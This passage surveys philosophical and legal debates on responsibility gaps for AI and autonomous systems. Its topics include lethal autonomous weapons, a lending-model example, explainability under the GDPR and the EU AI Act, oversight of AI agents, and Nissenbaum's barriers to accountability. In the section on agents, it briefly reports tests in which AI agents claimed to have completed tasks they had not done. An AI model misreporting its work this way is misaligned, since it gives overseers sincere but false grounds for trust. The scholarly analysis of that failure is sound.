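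Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for reasons such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow concludes that we cannot properly hold the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine responsible. An autonomous agent acts on its own ends, so the more autonomous the weapon is, the less we can blame the people who built it or sent it. But it is also hard to see how we could hold the weapon responsible. Sparrow expects even very advanced machines to be more than tools but less than full moral agents.

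The two arguments share a structure:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew, or could have known, that it might happen.
2. Some machines cause harms that neither their makers nor their users could control or foresee.
3. The machines are not responsible for these harms.
4. So nobody is responsible for them.
5. Somebody ought to be.

Without premise 5, there would be no gap. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but we do not think anything is missing. Matthias describes an accident of this kind, in which nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias worries about learning machines because he expects such cases to become common enough to threaten morality and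 the law of liability.

### Which sense does each premise need?

Matthias defines a responsible person as one who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or who is a proper target of attitudes such as resentment. These are roughly answerability and accountability, and premise 1 is much more plausible for accountability. We resent people for ill will or disregard, and someone who could not have foreseen a harm has usually shown neither. But the lift's designer can explain why she chose a system that learns, even if she could not have predicted the half-hour wait. Attributability depends on what an act expresses, and a harm that nobody foresaw rarely expresses anyone's character. The same is true of most accidents, so premise 5 is implausible for attributability.

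Sparrow supports premise 5 with the just war principle that it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death. Killing people without meeting this condition, he says, treats them "like vermin". He adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were, which is a demand for answerability. He also argues that war crimes prosecutions would be pointless if nobody could identify the culprits, which is a concern about liability. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* presents the whole objection as a worry that there would be nobody to punish. But an officer who explained why she deployed the weapon might satisfy the relatives without giving a court anyone to convict.

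Premise 2 covers fewer cases than Matthias suggests. He discusses a program used to look for lung cancer where there is no experienced pathologist. The programmer has made it err on the side of caution, knowing that it will tell some healthy people they have cancer, though not which ones. Foreseeing a kind of harm is often enough for blame. If the programmer is blameless, it is because the program does enough good to justify the risk. In a footnote, Matthias also allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings.

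In the lender case, the bank's team could easily have predicted the refusal, because 0.60 is less than 0.70. If the model also learned from its own decisions, the approval rate would fall to 60 out of 120, or 0.50, after it refused 20 more applicants from the district. The model would have changed in use, but anyone could have worked out how. The team may not have known about the branch's policy, but then they lacked information about the records rather than about how the machine learns.

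Sparrow's version does not make clear why, if a weapon has too little autonomy to bear responsibility, its autonomy should still relieve everyone else of it. A dangerous dog acts on its own impulses and is not morally responsible for biting someone, but its owner may still be to blame for letting it loose. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command solves the problem. Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem for some time, but he expects the increasing pace of battle to push armies to drop that requirement.

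### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow identified only one of several gaps. They distinguish four:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for a harm because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own conduct to one another. For example, a doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to give a patient the reasons for her diagnosis.
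- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation for what a public agency decided.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use AI are not aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent it from doing harm.

The gaps have different causes. Culpability gaps can come from unpredictable software or from the number of people involved. A car journey may depend on a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers and several regulators, each with a partial view. Large bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before machine learning. Public accountability gaps arise when officials hand discretion to technical experts, often in private companies whose work is hard to scrutinise. Active responsibility gaps can come from managers and engineers who think only about a system's technical benefits.

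The names of the four gaps do not match the philosophical senses of responsibility. Culpability is close to what Shoemaker calls accountability, while "moral accountability" is a duty to give reasons, so it is closer to answerability. Public accountability is a form of institutional accountability. Active responsibility concerns duties to prevent harm, so it resembles role responsibility. None of the four gaps is about attributability.

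The culpability gap is the only case in which nobody is responsible. The patient is still entitled to ask the doctor for her reasons, and the doctor is failing to give them. An engineer who ignores her duty to prevent harm still has that duty. These failings are serious, but the people who commit them are responsible. In The Irish Times (2023), Matthias himself said that to close the gap, we must take on big technology firms and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule". That is mainly a problem of enforcement, since a company that ignores a rule is already subject to it.

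Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think culpability gaps matter because people who can always avoid blame have less incentive to be careful, and because victims may go without compensation. They doubt that more explainable software or new liability laws would be enough. They recommend "meaningful human control", which means designing a system, together with the people and organisations around it, to respond to the relevant human reasons and capacities. This could prevent some gaps, but it does not identify who is responsible once a harm has occurred.

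### Tracing harm to those who delegated

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) accepts premise 2 for some unforeseen harms but rejects premise 1. Someone who delegates a task gives up control over how it is done, but may still be responsible for the result. Porter thinks this also applies to delegating to a machine.

In one of Porter's examples, Jacinta is in a self-driving car when a child runs into the road. Patchy sunlight delays the car's sensors. The car alerts Jacinta to take over, but she doesn't have enough time, and the car injures the child. Porter holds that the injury is attributable to Jacinta as if she had been driving, and equally to the regulators who approved the car and the developers who confirmed that it was ready.

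Porter does not think that setting something in motion is enough to make someone responsible for the harm that results. The organiser of a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. Delegation also involves authorising a substitute to act in one's name. Porter follows Scanlon in using "attributable" to mean that Jacinta is open to moral appraisal for the injury, not that the injury reveals her character. Blame needs a further argument. The people who delegated are to blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if their purpose did not justify that risk.

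Porter replies to the objection that this makes too many people responsible by counting only those who took the final decision at each level. Porter would also require developers and regulators to put their names to their decisions and document them. How far an authorisation extends is less clear. If a manager asks her assistant to book a meeting room and he assaults the caterer, he has not done so in her name. But Porter's principle covers every consequence of what the system does, including those very unlike anything its users authorised. The harms that are hardest to foresee are often of this kind, and the principle is weakest when applied to them, though they give the strongest argument for a responsibility gap.

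### Taking responsibility without being to blame

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that nobody may be to blame for a harm, but argues that computing professionals should still take responsibility for it. If a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy onto a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unharmed and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood something about being parents.

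Goetze says the parents are morally entangled with the child, meaning that it is unclear where their own agency ends and the child's behaviour begins. Developers have a similar relationship with their systems. They choose the training data, set the system's goal and decide when training is complete. If the system harms someone, they should do some of what a blameworthy person would have to do, such as apologise, explain what happened and change the system.

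Under strict liability, the law can already make people pay for harms that were not their fault, as it does with the owners of straying livestock. Goetze thinks this could be good policy for autonomous systems but that it addresses the wrong question, because it determines only who pays, and not how we should judge them or how they should treat the victim. Goetze prefers to build on duties that people already recognise.

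However, Goetze also holds that these duties are stronger the more important the relevant role is to a person's identity. A developer who is devoted to her work would then owe a victim more than a colleague who made the same contribution but cares only about the salary. It is hard to see why the victim's claim should depend on the developer's devotion. Goetze could instead base the duties on what each developer did and what she was supposed to guard against, but the view would then be much like Kiener's.

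### Too many people to question

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this strict answerability because it requires no fault. Williams's lorry driver, who kept to the speed limit and still hit a child, meets both conditions. The driver owes the family an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident.

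Kiener bases this on John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had a reason to protect the child, and now that he has failed, the next best thing is to answer to the family. If he dismissed the death as bad luck and walked away, he would wrong them again.

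Strict answerability can easily extend to several of the people behind an AI system. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol's software speeds up a car when it wrongly detects a gap in the fog, and Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip poorly. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener thinks both people are answerable for the whole crash, since each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people become involved. But Carol would not be answerable if she had only designed a faulty backup system that never came into operation.

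We cannot question every engineer, tester, regulator and user, but picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone can volunteer to take responsibility, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable. An injured pedestrian might still find this little better than having nobody responsible if each volunteer could only say that they did their best.

Shoemaker would deny that the lorry driver is answerable at all, because the accident reflects no judgment that the driver endorses or has reason to revise. He could accept that the driver should speak to the family, but explain this as decency rather than responsibility. Kiener also considers the objection that nobody is to blame even if many people are answerable. He replies that once people reliably answer for harms, we need blame only if their answers reveal a fault. This reply is convincing where everyone took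 proper care, since resentment would not be fitting anyway. Kiener thereby concedes that a gap in accountability can exist, but denies that we need to fill it.

### Would a gap matter?

Kiener names Peter Königs and John Danaher as philosophers who deny that a gap is a problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, describe Königs as holding that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. They can certainly absorb some of it, since insurance and taxes already pay for accidents that are nobody's fault, and liability can give companies a reason to be careful. No institution can supply a fitting target for resentment where none exists, but people injured by lightning also lack one.

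Danaher first described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite his warning that people may then look for a scapegoat. But the title of his later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), suggests that a gap might be welcome when a choice is tragic. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. A doctor who has to choose may feel guilty for years, and an automated system could spare her that. But someone at the hospital still chose the system, and the family of the patient who died can ask that person why. Relieving the doctor of guilt is a benefit only if the hospital still has to explain itself.

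Tigard denies the gap outright in *There is no AI responsibility gap* (2021). According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, he proposes a corrective form of responsibility that looks forward instead of back. But a person can put something right without having been responsible for it. An engineer who joins the bank next year could correct the lending model, but she would not be responsible for refusing this year's applicant.

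### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga offer a mathematical argument for a gap. They consider groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. For example, a doctor reviews the recommendations of a treatment system and feeds her conclusions back into a diagnostic model. They ask whether we can give each member of the group a share of responsibility for every type of outcome, subject to four axioms:

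- Attributability: only members who had a causal effect on the outcome have a share.
- Foreseeability bound: no member's share is greater than the probability they could have given to the outcome, based on what they did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent from 0 to 1 on how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and on how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply the two scores to measure the agent's autonomy. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in the loop. They argue that the loop has some outcomes that no member can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ, so no member's share of responsibility can exceed 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness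 requires a total of 1, which is impossible when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

For a loop of three members, the threshold is about 0.667. If Λ is 0.7, each share is at most 0.3 and the total is at most 0.9, which leaves at least a tenth of the responsibility with nobody. An invented group of traders and trading agents falls just below the threshold, at 0.621. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a group without a loop is always governable. They ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which confirmed that the formulas behave as predicted but not that the model describes real systems.

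The result depends on axioms that we have good reason to reject. Completeness treats responsibility as a pie to be divided, which Kiener argues is a mistake. The law does not always divide it either, since courts can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. The foreseeability bound is even less plausible. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills him. The chance of death was one in six, so the bound limits the man's share of responsibility to a sixth. If nobody else contributed, the shares fall short of the total of 1 that completeness requires. The axioms therefore create a responsibility gap even in a killing that involves no AI.

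The limit on foresight is also doubtful, because people can often predict an outcome without knowing what the agents are thinking. If a trading group loses money nine days out of ten, each of its traders can foresee a loss on any given day with a probability of 0.9.

Despite its name, the attributability axiom concerns causal responsibility, not character. The theorem is about dividing responsibility into individual shares, as a court might when it apportions damages. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. The theorem also leaves open whether anyone in the group can properly be asked for reasons, and whether anger at any of them would be fitting.

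### Where a gap remains

| Sense of responsibility | Does a gap remain? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | No | People who build and use a system contribute to what it does. |
| Role responsibility | No, where people have duties to prevent the harm | Someone who neglects a duty still has it. |
| Attributability | Often nobody is responsible, but nothing is missing | An unforeseen harm rarely expresses anyone's character. |
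| Answerability | Not for decisions to build or use the system; disputed for the harm itself | Kiener requires only a contribution and an obligation to guard against the harm, while Shoemaker requires that it reflect a person's judgment. |
| Accountability | Yes, if nobody showed disregard for those harmed | Anger would not be fitting, though Kiener doubts that we need a target for it. |
| Institutional accountability | Sometimes | It depends on whether some body can demand an explanation and impose consequences. |
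| Liability | Only where the law leaves one | The law can make someone pay without finding fault. |

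## What must people answer for when a model makes the decision?

Even when nobody is to blame for a harm, we can ask the people who chose to use a system why they chose it. It is less clear what answer they owe, and to whom. If a bank tells a refused applicant her score, she may still not know why it was right to refuse her.

### Answering to the person affected

The usual argument for explainable AI (systems whose outputs people can understand) starts from the knowledge condition. Someone who relies on a model she does not understand is, in a sense, ignorant of what she is doing. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) connects this with Aristotle, who lists the instrument an agent is using among the things the agent may be ignorant of. A banker who cannot explain why a system recommends refusing credit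 does not know her instrument well enough.

Coeckelbergh adds a second reason, which he thinks may be more important. Responsibility also involves the people affected by what someone does, and they may demand reasons. The banker therefore fails in two ways, because she does not know what she is doing and cannot give the applicant reasons. On this view, the aim is for a human to be able to explain the decision, and a system's technical explainability is only a means to that.

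People do not expect one another to explain everything that led to a decision, so a system only needs to be transparent enough for its user to pick out what the applicant wants to know. The bank also needs staff who are willing and able to do this, and Coeckelbergh suggests asking the people affected what kind of explanation they need. Some systems, such as those used in high-frequency trading, act too fast for anyone to answer in time. He thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation in such cases.

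Coeckelbergh wants people to have a right to an explanation, and not only a right to know that someone is using AI and what it does. He bases this right on the decision's effect on them, but being affected is not enough by itself. A baker loses income when a regular customer starts buying bread elsewhere, but she has no right to hear the customer's reasons. Someone applying to a bank is in a different position because the bank has obligations to the people it assesses. It should judge them fairly, for example, and they cannot tell whether it has done so until they know its reasons.

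In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) supply the missing condition, which is that someone has standing to demand an answer if the other party's role includes protecting her interests. With that condition added, Coeckelbergh's argument supports more than a duty to inform. The applicant could know exactly how the model works and still not know whether the bank had good reason to use it on her. Coeckelbergh concludes that people may demand both explanations and reasons, but the argument does not settle how good the bank's reasons have to be.

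### Explaining and justifying

Tollon argued that AI systems can explain their outputs but not justify them. People who speak for a system can also explain its outputs without justifying them.

An explanation can become more detailed without justifying the decision. A bank that refuses an applicant could tell her that her score fell below the threshold, then that the score was her district's past approval rate, and then that a branch's unwritten policy had lowered that rate. Each fact explains more, but the last one counts against the refusal.

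People can also justify a decision without fully explaining it. A doctor may be right to prescribe a drug that works in trials, even if nobody knows how it works. A bank might defend an opaque model by showing that it rejects fewer reliable borrowers than the bank's loan officers did. But this evidence is about applicants in general, so a particular applicant could accept it and still ask whether the model was wrong about her. The bank could not answer without some explanation of her result.

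Publishing information about a system does not guarantee that anyone will have to justify using it. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, distinguish transparency, making relevant information available, from intelligibility, making it understandable. An organisation can provide both without being asked. Williams and colleagues argue that such requirements achieve little without institutional accountability, in which someone can call the organisation to account for them. Without such accountability, the bank could publish its formula in plain language and never have to defend the formula.

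### Four replies to a refused applicant

The table lists four replies the applicant might hear when she asks why the bank refused her, and shows which meet Shoemaker's demand for "instead of" reasons.

| Reply | Who could give it | Does it give "instead of" reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| "The computer decided." | Anyone at the bank | No |
| "Your score was 0.60, and we refuse anyone below 0.70." | The bank's team, or a loan officer who can see the score | No |
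| "You would have passed if your district's approval rate had been at least 0.70." | The bank's team | No |
| "We relied on this model and these records, instead of checking your own finances, because…" | Whoever chose to use the system, with information from the team and the vendor | Yes, if the speaker can see the case for checking her finances |

Goetze's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation which warned that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Saying "the computer decided" is also misleading, because the team set the threshold and someone at the bank chose to act on the scores. A loan officer who has no power to change the result may still be honest in saying it, but she should then tell the applicant who can change it. If she can overrule the system,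 letting the refusal stand was her own decision, and she owes the applicant her reasons.

The score and threshold are more useful. If the bank also tells the applicant that her score is just her district's past approval rate, she learns that the model ignored her income and debts, which gives her grounds to complain. But she does not learn why the threshold is 0.70 instead of 0.60, a threshold she would have passed. To explain that, the team would need reasons from outside the model, such as how many defaults the bank can afford.

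A statement of what would have changed the result describes what the model would have done with different data. Although it mentions an alternative, it is not an "instead of" reason, because it doesn't explain why the bank preferred refusing the applicant to lending to her. Its value depends on which data the team imagines changing. A higher income would have made no difference, while a different district might have, but few people can move house to get a loan. The most revealing change is to the records. If the branch had approved just 10 of the 30 people it refused under its policy, the district's rate would have been 0.70 and the applicant would have passed. The team can tell her this only if someone documented the policy or is willing to disclose it.

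Defending the choice of model means comparing it with an alternative the bank had. A manager might say that she used the district's approval rate because it costs almost nothing, while checking each applicant's finances takes a week. If she sees that the check would have been fairer and can say why she still decided against it, she meets Shoemaker's demand. Her justification is poor, because past approvals show what the branch did and not whether borrowers repaid, but being answerable does not require a good answer. The applicant can now dispute the manager's judgment with someone who is able to change it.

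Even a good defence of the model may not fully answer the applicant. Any workable rule gets some cases wrong, so she can accept the rule and still ask why nobody made an exception for her. Goetze gives the example of students, who may qualify for a favourable loan despite having no credit history. An applicant can tell a human adviser that she is a student, but an automated system cannot take this into account unless its makers provided for it. The bank therefore owes her either a reason for refusing her in particular or a defence of leaving no room for exceptions. Goetze thinks that if nobody can explain a system's decisions, its makers and users should replace it. A defence written by a language model would not help, since it need not reflect what anyone at the bank considered.

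### What European law requires

In 2019 Coeckelbergh read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as giving people a right to information but not to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted it more generously in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

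The Austrian court appointed an expert to help it work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the woman's data, the mathematical formula and the value she received for each factor. To let her check these, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice put more weight on whether she could understand the answer. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The agency had to explain the system however complex it was, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency thought an answer would reveal trade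 secrets, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers.

The words "actually applied" matter because an agency could otherwise satisfy a customer with a plausible story about its system. The Court also said the right is mainly meant to help people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. An explanation therefore gives them a basis for demanding a justification, but the ruling does not itself require the agency to defend its choice of method.

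In the lender case, "The computer decided" would plainly not be enough. The bank would probably have to tell the applicant that her score was her district's past approval rate, and it might add what would have changed the result. But if it considered only changes to her own data, she would learn that her district mattered, though not that the branch's policy had distorted the district's record. The bank might also point out that this right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, and say that its loan officer made the decision. That defence is weak if the officer only passes on what the system returns.

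The EU AI Act's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, Article 86, makes the loan officer's involvement less of an obstacle. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, so a person may also be involved. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system to explain its role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The bank would therefore have to describe more than the model's output. But Article 86 also provides for an explanation and does not expressly require the bank to justify its choice of model.

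The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mentions delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements for enforcing the Act. Under the amended EU AI Act's *Entry into Force and Application*, Article 113, the main obligations for systems such as credit scoring start on 2 December 2027, but these obligations are in Chapter III, which does not include Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendments left the general starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the main changes, lists none to Article 86.

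A bank could object that Article 86 does not yet cover any system, because the rule for classifying systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses. If her reading is correct, she might have a right under the Act to an explanation before the bank has a duty under the Act to tell her that it used AI. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records a grace period for that duty. The GDPR already requires such notice for fully automated decisions.

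### Answering for what an agent does

An AI agent is harder to predict than the bank's model because it plans and carries out many actions that nobody has individually approved. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, answering some, declining others and scheduling meetings. The agent would save her little time if she had to approve every action, but if she only looked for overall patterns afterwards, she might notice a problem too late.

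They propose that she exercise "anticipatory" oversight. Before the agent starts, she specifies its purposes, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must refer a decision to her. She then reviews what it did and revises her instructions. Some of her values will become clear to her only during this review. For example, she may not think to write down that her students' requests come first until she sees that the agent has been declining them.

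Suppose the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. Baum and colleagues hold that the group leader must answer to the collaborator who wrote it, even if the leader could not have foreseen the mistake. They rely on Kiener's strict answerability, which does not require fault. The leader might answer by justifying what happened, or by admitting that her instructions had a gap and offering the excuse that she could not reasonably have known about it. She owes an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent chose that recipient.

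Shoemaker objects that a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what happened. The group leader had no such opportunity if the mistake was unforeseeable. Kiener replies that she had one earlier, when she could take precautions against leaks. The reason to take those precautions was that leaks harm her collaborators, which is also the reason against this leak. She could therefore respond to that reason without foreseeing this particular mistake.

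The reply is persuasive for harms that her role requires her to guard against. Someone trusted with confidential work has to protect it against any kind of leak. She need not answer in the same way for a harm wholly outside her role. This limit avoids a problem with Porter's principle, which extends to consequences very unlike anything a person authorised.

Shoemaker could still say that the group leader is answering for her instructions and not for the leak. The leader can explain why she let the agent forward attachments instead of requiring it to ask her first. She cannot give reasons of her own for sending this manuscript to this person instead of to someone else, because she made no such choice. A person can therefore owe an answer for an act she authorised without foreseeing it, but any "instead of" reasons she gives will be about what she authorised and how she supervised the agent.

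How well the group leader can answer for an agent's work depends on how well she oversees it. Baum and colleagues accept that written instructions and regular reviews can create an illusion of control. They cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed. If the group leader relied on such a report, she could give her collaborator a sincere but false answer. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should put off using high-risk agents that they cannot yet oversee properly.

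They limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents, and say that applying it to an institution would take further work. In a bank, one employee might write an agent's instructions, another review its decisions and a third speak to the applicant. The third employee may then be unable to explain a choice that someone else made.

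## How is responsibility divided among the people who build and use a system?

When several employees share the work of running a system, the one who speaks to a refused applicant may be unable to explain the others' choices. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers would make this kind of difficulty common. She described four barriers to accountability for harms that involve software: the number of people who contribute ("many hands"), the habit of treating errors as unavoidable "bugs", the use of the computer as a scapegoat, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Nissenbaum and three colleagues, including Cooper and Laufer, argue that machine learning has made all four harder to overcome.

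### Causation and fault

Nissenbaum took her account of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. On this account, a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it by doing something faulty. A careful driver whose brakes fail without warning is not to blame for the crash he causes, because he did nothing faulty. A driver who is texting at a red light when another car runs into him is not to blame either, because his texting did not cause the crash. Fault can be intentional, reckless or negligent, so a person can be to blame without bearing anyone ill will.

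As Cooper and colleagues explain, Nissenbaum calls people accountable when they step forward to answer for harms they are to blame for. She expected this to happen less often, sometimes because people honestly could not tell who was to blame and sometimes because they preferred to avoid the question. When many people are involved (the problem of "many hands"), it is hard to see who caused a harm, and calling an error a bug makes it hard to see whether anyone was at fault. Blaming the computer shifts attention to something that cannot be to blame. Disclaimers of liability let people who are to blame avoid answering for the harm.

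### The four barriers in machine learning

Nissenbaum found many hands at four levels. No one person in a company makes every decision about a program. Separate groups of engineers write its parts, and some parts come from outside the company. The program then has to work with other programs and with hardware that may fail. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, applies the idea to the Therac-25, a radiation machine that had two prominent software errors, a failed microswitch and fewer safety features than earlier versions.

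Machine learning involves still more people. One group may decide what a model should predict and collect the data, another may train many versions and pick the best, and a third may monitor that version in use. A bias that enters with the data can grow when the second group picks a model. Many developers also adapt a large company's general-purpose model to a narrow task. If the adapted model treats some people unfairly, the company may be at fault for not saying what its model was suited to, or the developers for not checking. Cooper and colleagues think people can meet the technical challenge of tracing such harms.

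Nissenbaum observed that people treat bugs as an inevitable part of "a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". In 1996 this was often an excuse, but some errors in machine learning are unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers can say they expected any particular mistake, since about 6 results in 100 will be wrong. If the system does worse in hospitals, they can call the shortfall a bug. Both statements may be true, but someone still decided that 94% was good enough to use on patients. Errors also stop counting as unavoidable once programmers have a tool that catches them, and failing to use it can then be negligent.

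Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Machine learning also lets people blame chance or mathematics. Showing a model the same training examples in a different order can noticeably change how well it detects tumours, so developers may attribute a missed tumour to randomness. When critics found bias in risk scores from Northpointe's software, the company replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one by which its scores showed no bias. The definitions do conflict, but that does not justify the company's choice of definition.

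Companies still claim strong property rights in software while using their terms of service to refuse liability. Cooper and colleagues add that some now cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and that makers of robots and vehicles may blame users for misusing products that came with unclear instructions. The researchers favour strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent a harm, so that victims are compensated even when nobody can trace the fault. This rule would determine who pays for a harm without determining who has to explain it.

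The barriers can change. Many computer scientists traced unfair discrimination to biased training data and looked for ways to correct it, rather than treating it as a bug or an inherent property of machine learning. Cooper and colleagues hope that researchers will take the same approach to problems such as violations of privacy.

### Answering to a forum

Nissenbaum wanted those to blame to step forward, but some will do so only if someone can make them. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, therefore defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as an official or a whole organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, parliament, superior or journalist, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

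Bovens traces the word "accountability" back to bookkeeping. In 1085, William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they owned, and his agents listed it in the Domesday Books. Rulers then held their subjects to account, whereas citizens now expect to hold the authorities to account.

Being held to account differs from volunteering information because the actor may face consequences. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people without the power to impose sanctions, and because a forum may approve of what the actor did and even reward it. He also separates accountability from transparency, because an organisation can publish information without any particular forum examining it. Consulting the public about a future policy is not accountability either, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done.

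Lindberg objects that talking about actors and forums only renames the parts of an older idea and blurs the difference between accountability and other limits on power. He also counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of "accountability". That is a good reason to avoid coining new ones, but Bovens's version at least gives a way to check whether an arrangement counts as accountability.

Cooper and colleagues draw four questions from Bovens: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. Those accountable may include people who did not cause the harm, such as a corporate officer whose position enables her to explain it or a company with enough money to pay. The forum to which they are accountable may include journalists, regulators and advocates as well as victims. The question about circumstances covers what the actor owes the forum, such as an explanation or a response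 to criticism. Cooper and colleagues think Feinberg's account helps answer who is accountable and to whom. Being to blame for a harm is almost always enough to make someone accountable, and a person who suffers a harm for which someone is to blame almost always belongs in the forum.

In the lender case, the bank could be answerable to the applicants it refuses or to everyone who lives in the district, since the district's low score puts them all at risk of refusal. If it answers each applicant separately, it may never have to explain its treatment of the district to anyone.

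### The same words in different fields

Political scientists and computer scientists use several of the philosophers' terms differently. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, for example, uses "answerability" for the first step of Bovens's accountability relationship, in which the actor gives its reasons to the forum.

| Term | In Shoemaker's theory | In other work |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | An act expresses the person's character. | Cooper and colleagues: an actor brought an outcome about. Porter and colleagues: the actor also did so voluntarily and could have foreseen it. |
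| Answerability | The person could see and weigh reasons against the act as well as for it. | *An Interactionist View of Accountability*: the actor meets an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. |
| Accountability | Anger or gratitude fits the person because of how they regarded others. | Bovens: the actor has to answer to a forum and may face consequences. Cooper and colleagues, following Nissenbaum: people who are to blame step forward to answer. |

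Institutional accountability therefore includes a form of answerability, but it does not require anyone to have shown ill regard. A regulator can question a bank every year and always be satisfied with the answers. If the bank's managers hear "accountable" as an accusation, they may resist an ordinary inspection. They may also make the opposite mistake of thinking that, because they filed every report, no applicant could have reason to resent them.

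Confusing causation with blame can also hide useful information. Porter and colleagues cite guidance in which NHS England tells patient safety investigators not to use the word "cause", because it is "strongly associated with blame and liability". Investigators still have to find out what caused an incident if they want to prevent the next one.

Cooper and colleagues use Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability, but they describe attributability as bringing about an outcome. For Watson, it concerned what an act shows about a person's values. If an investigator finds that a loan refusal is "attributable" to a loan officer, meaning only that she issued it, a reader who knows Watson's work may conclude that the refusal reflects badly on her character.

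Equating responsibility with liability is a common mistake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Asking only who must pay overlooks people who owe an explanation but not compensation.

### Porter and colleagues' framework

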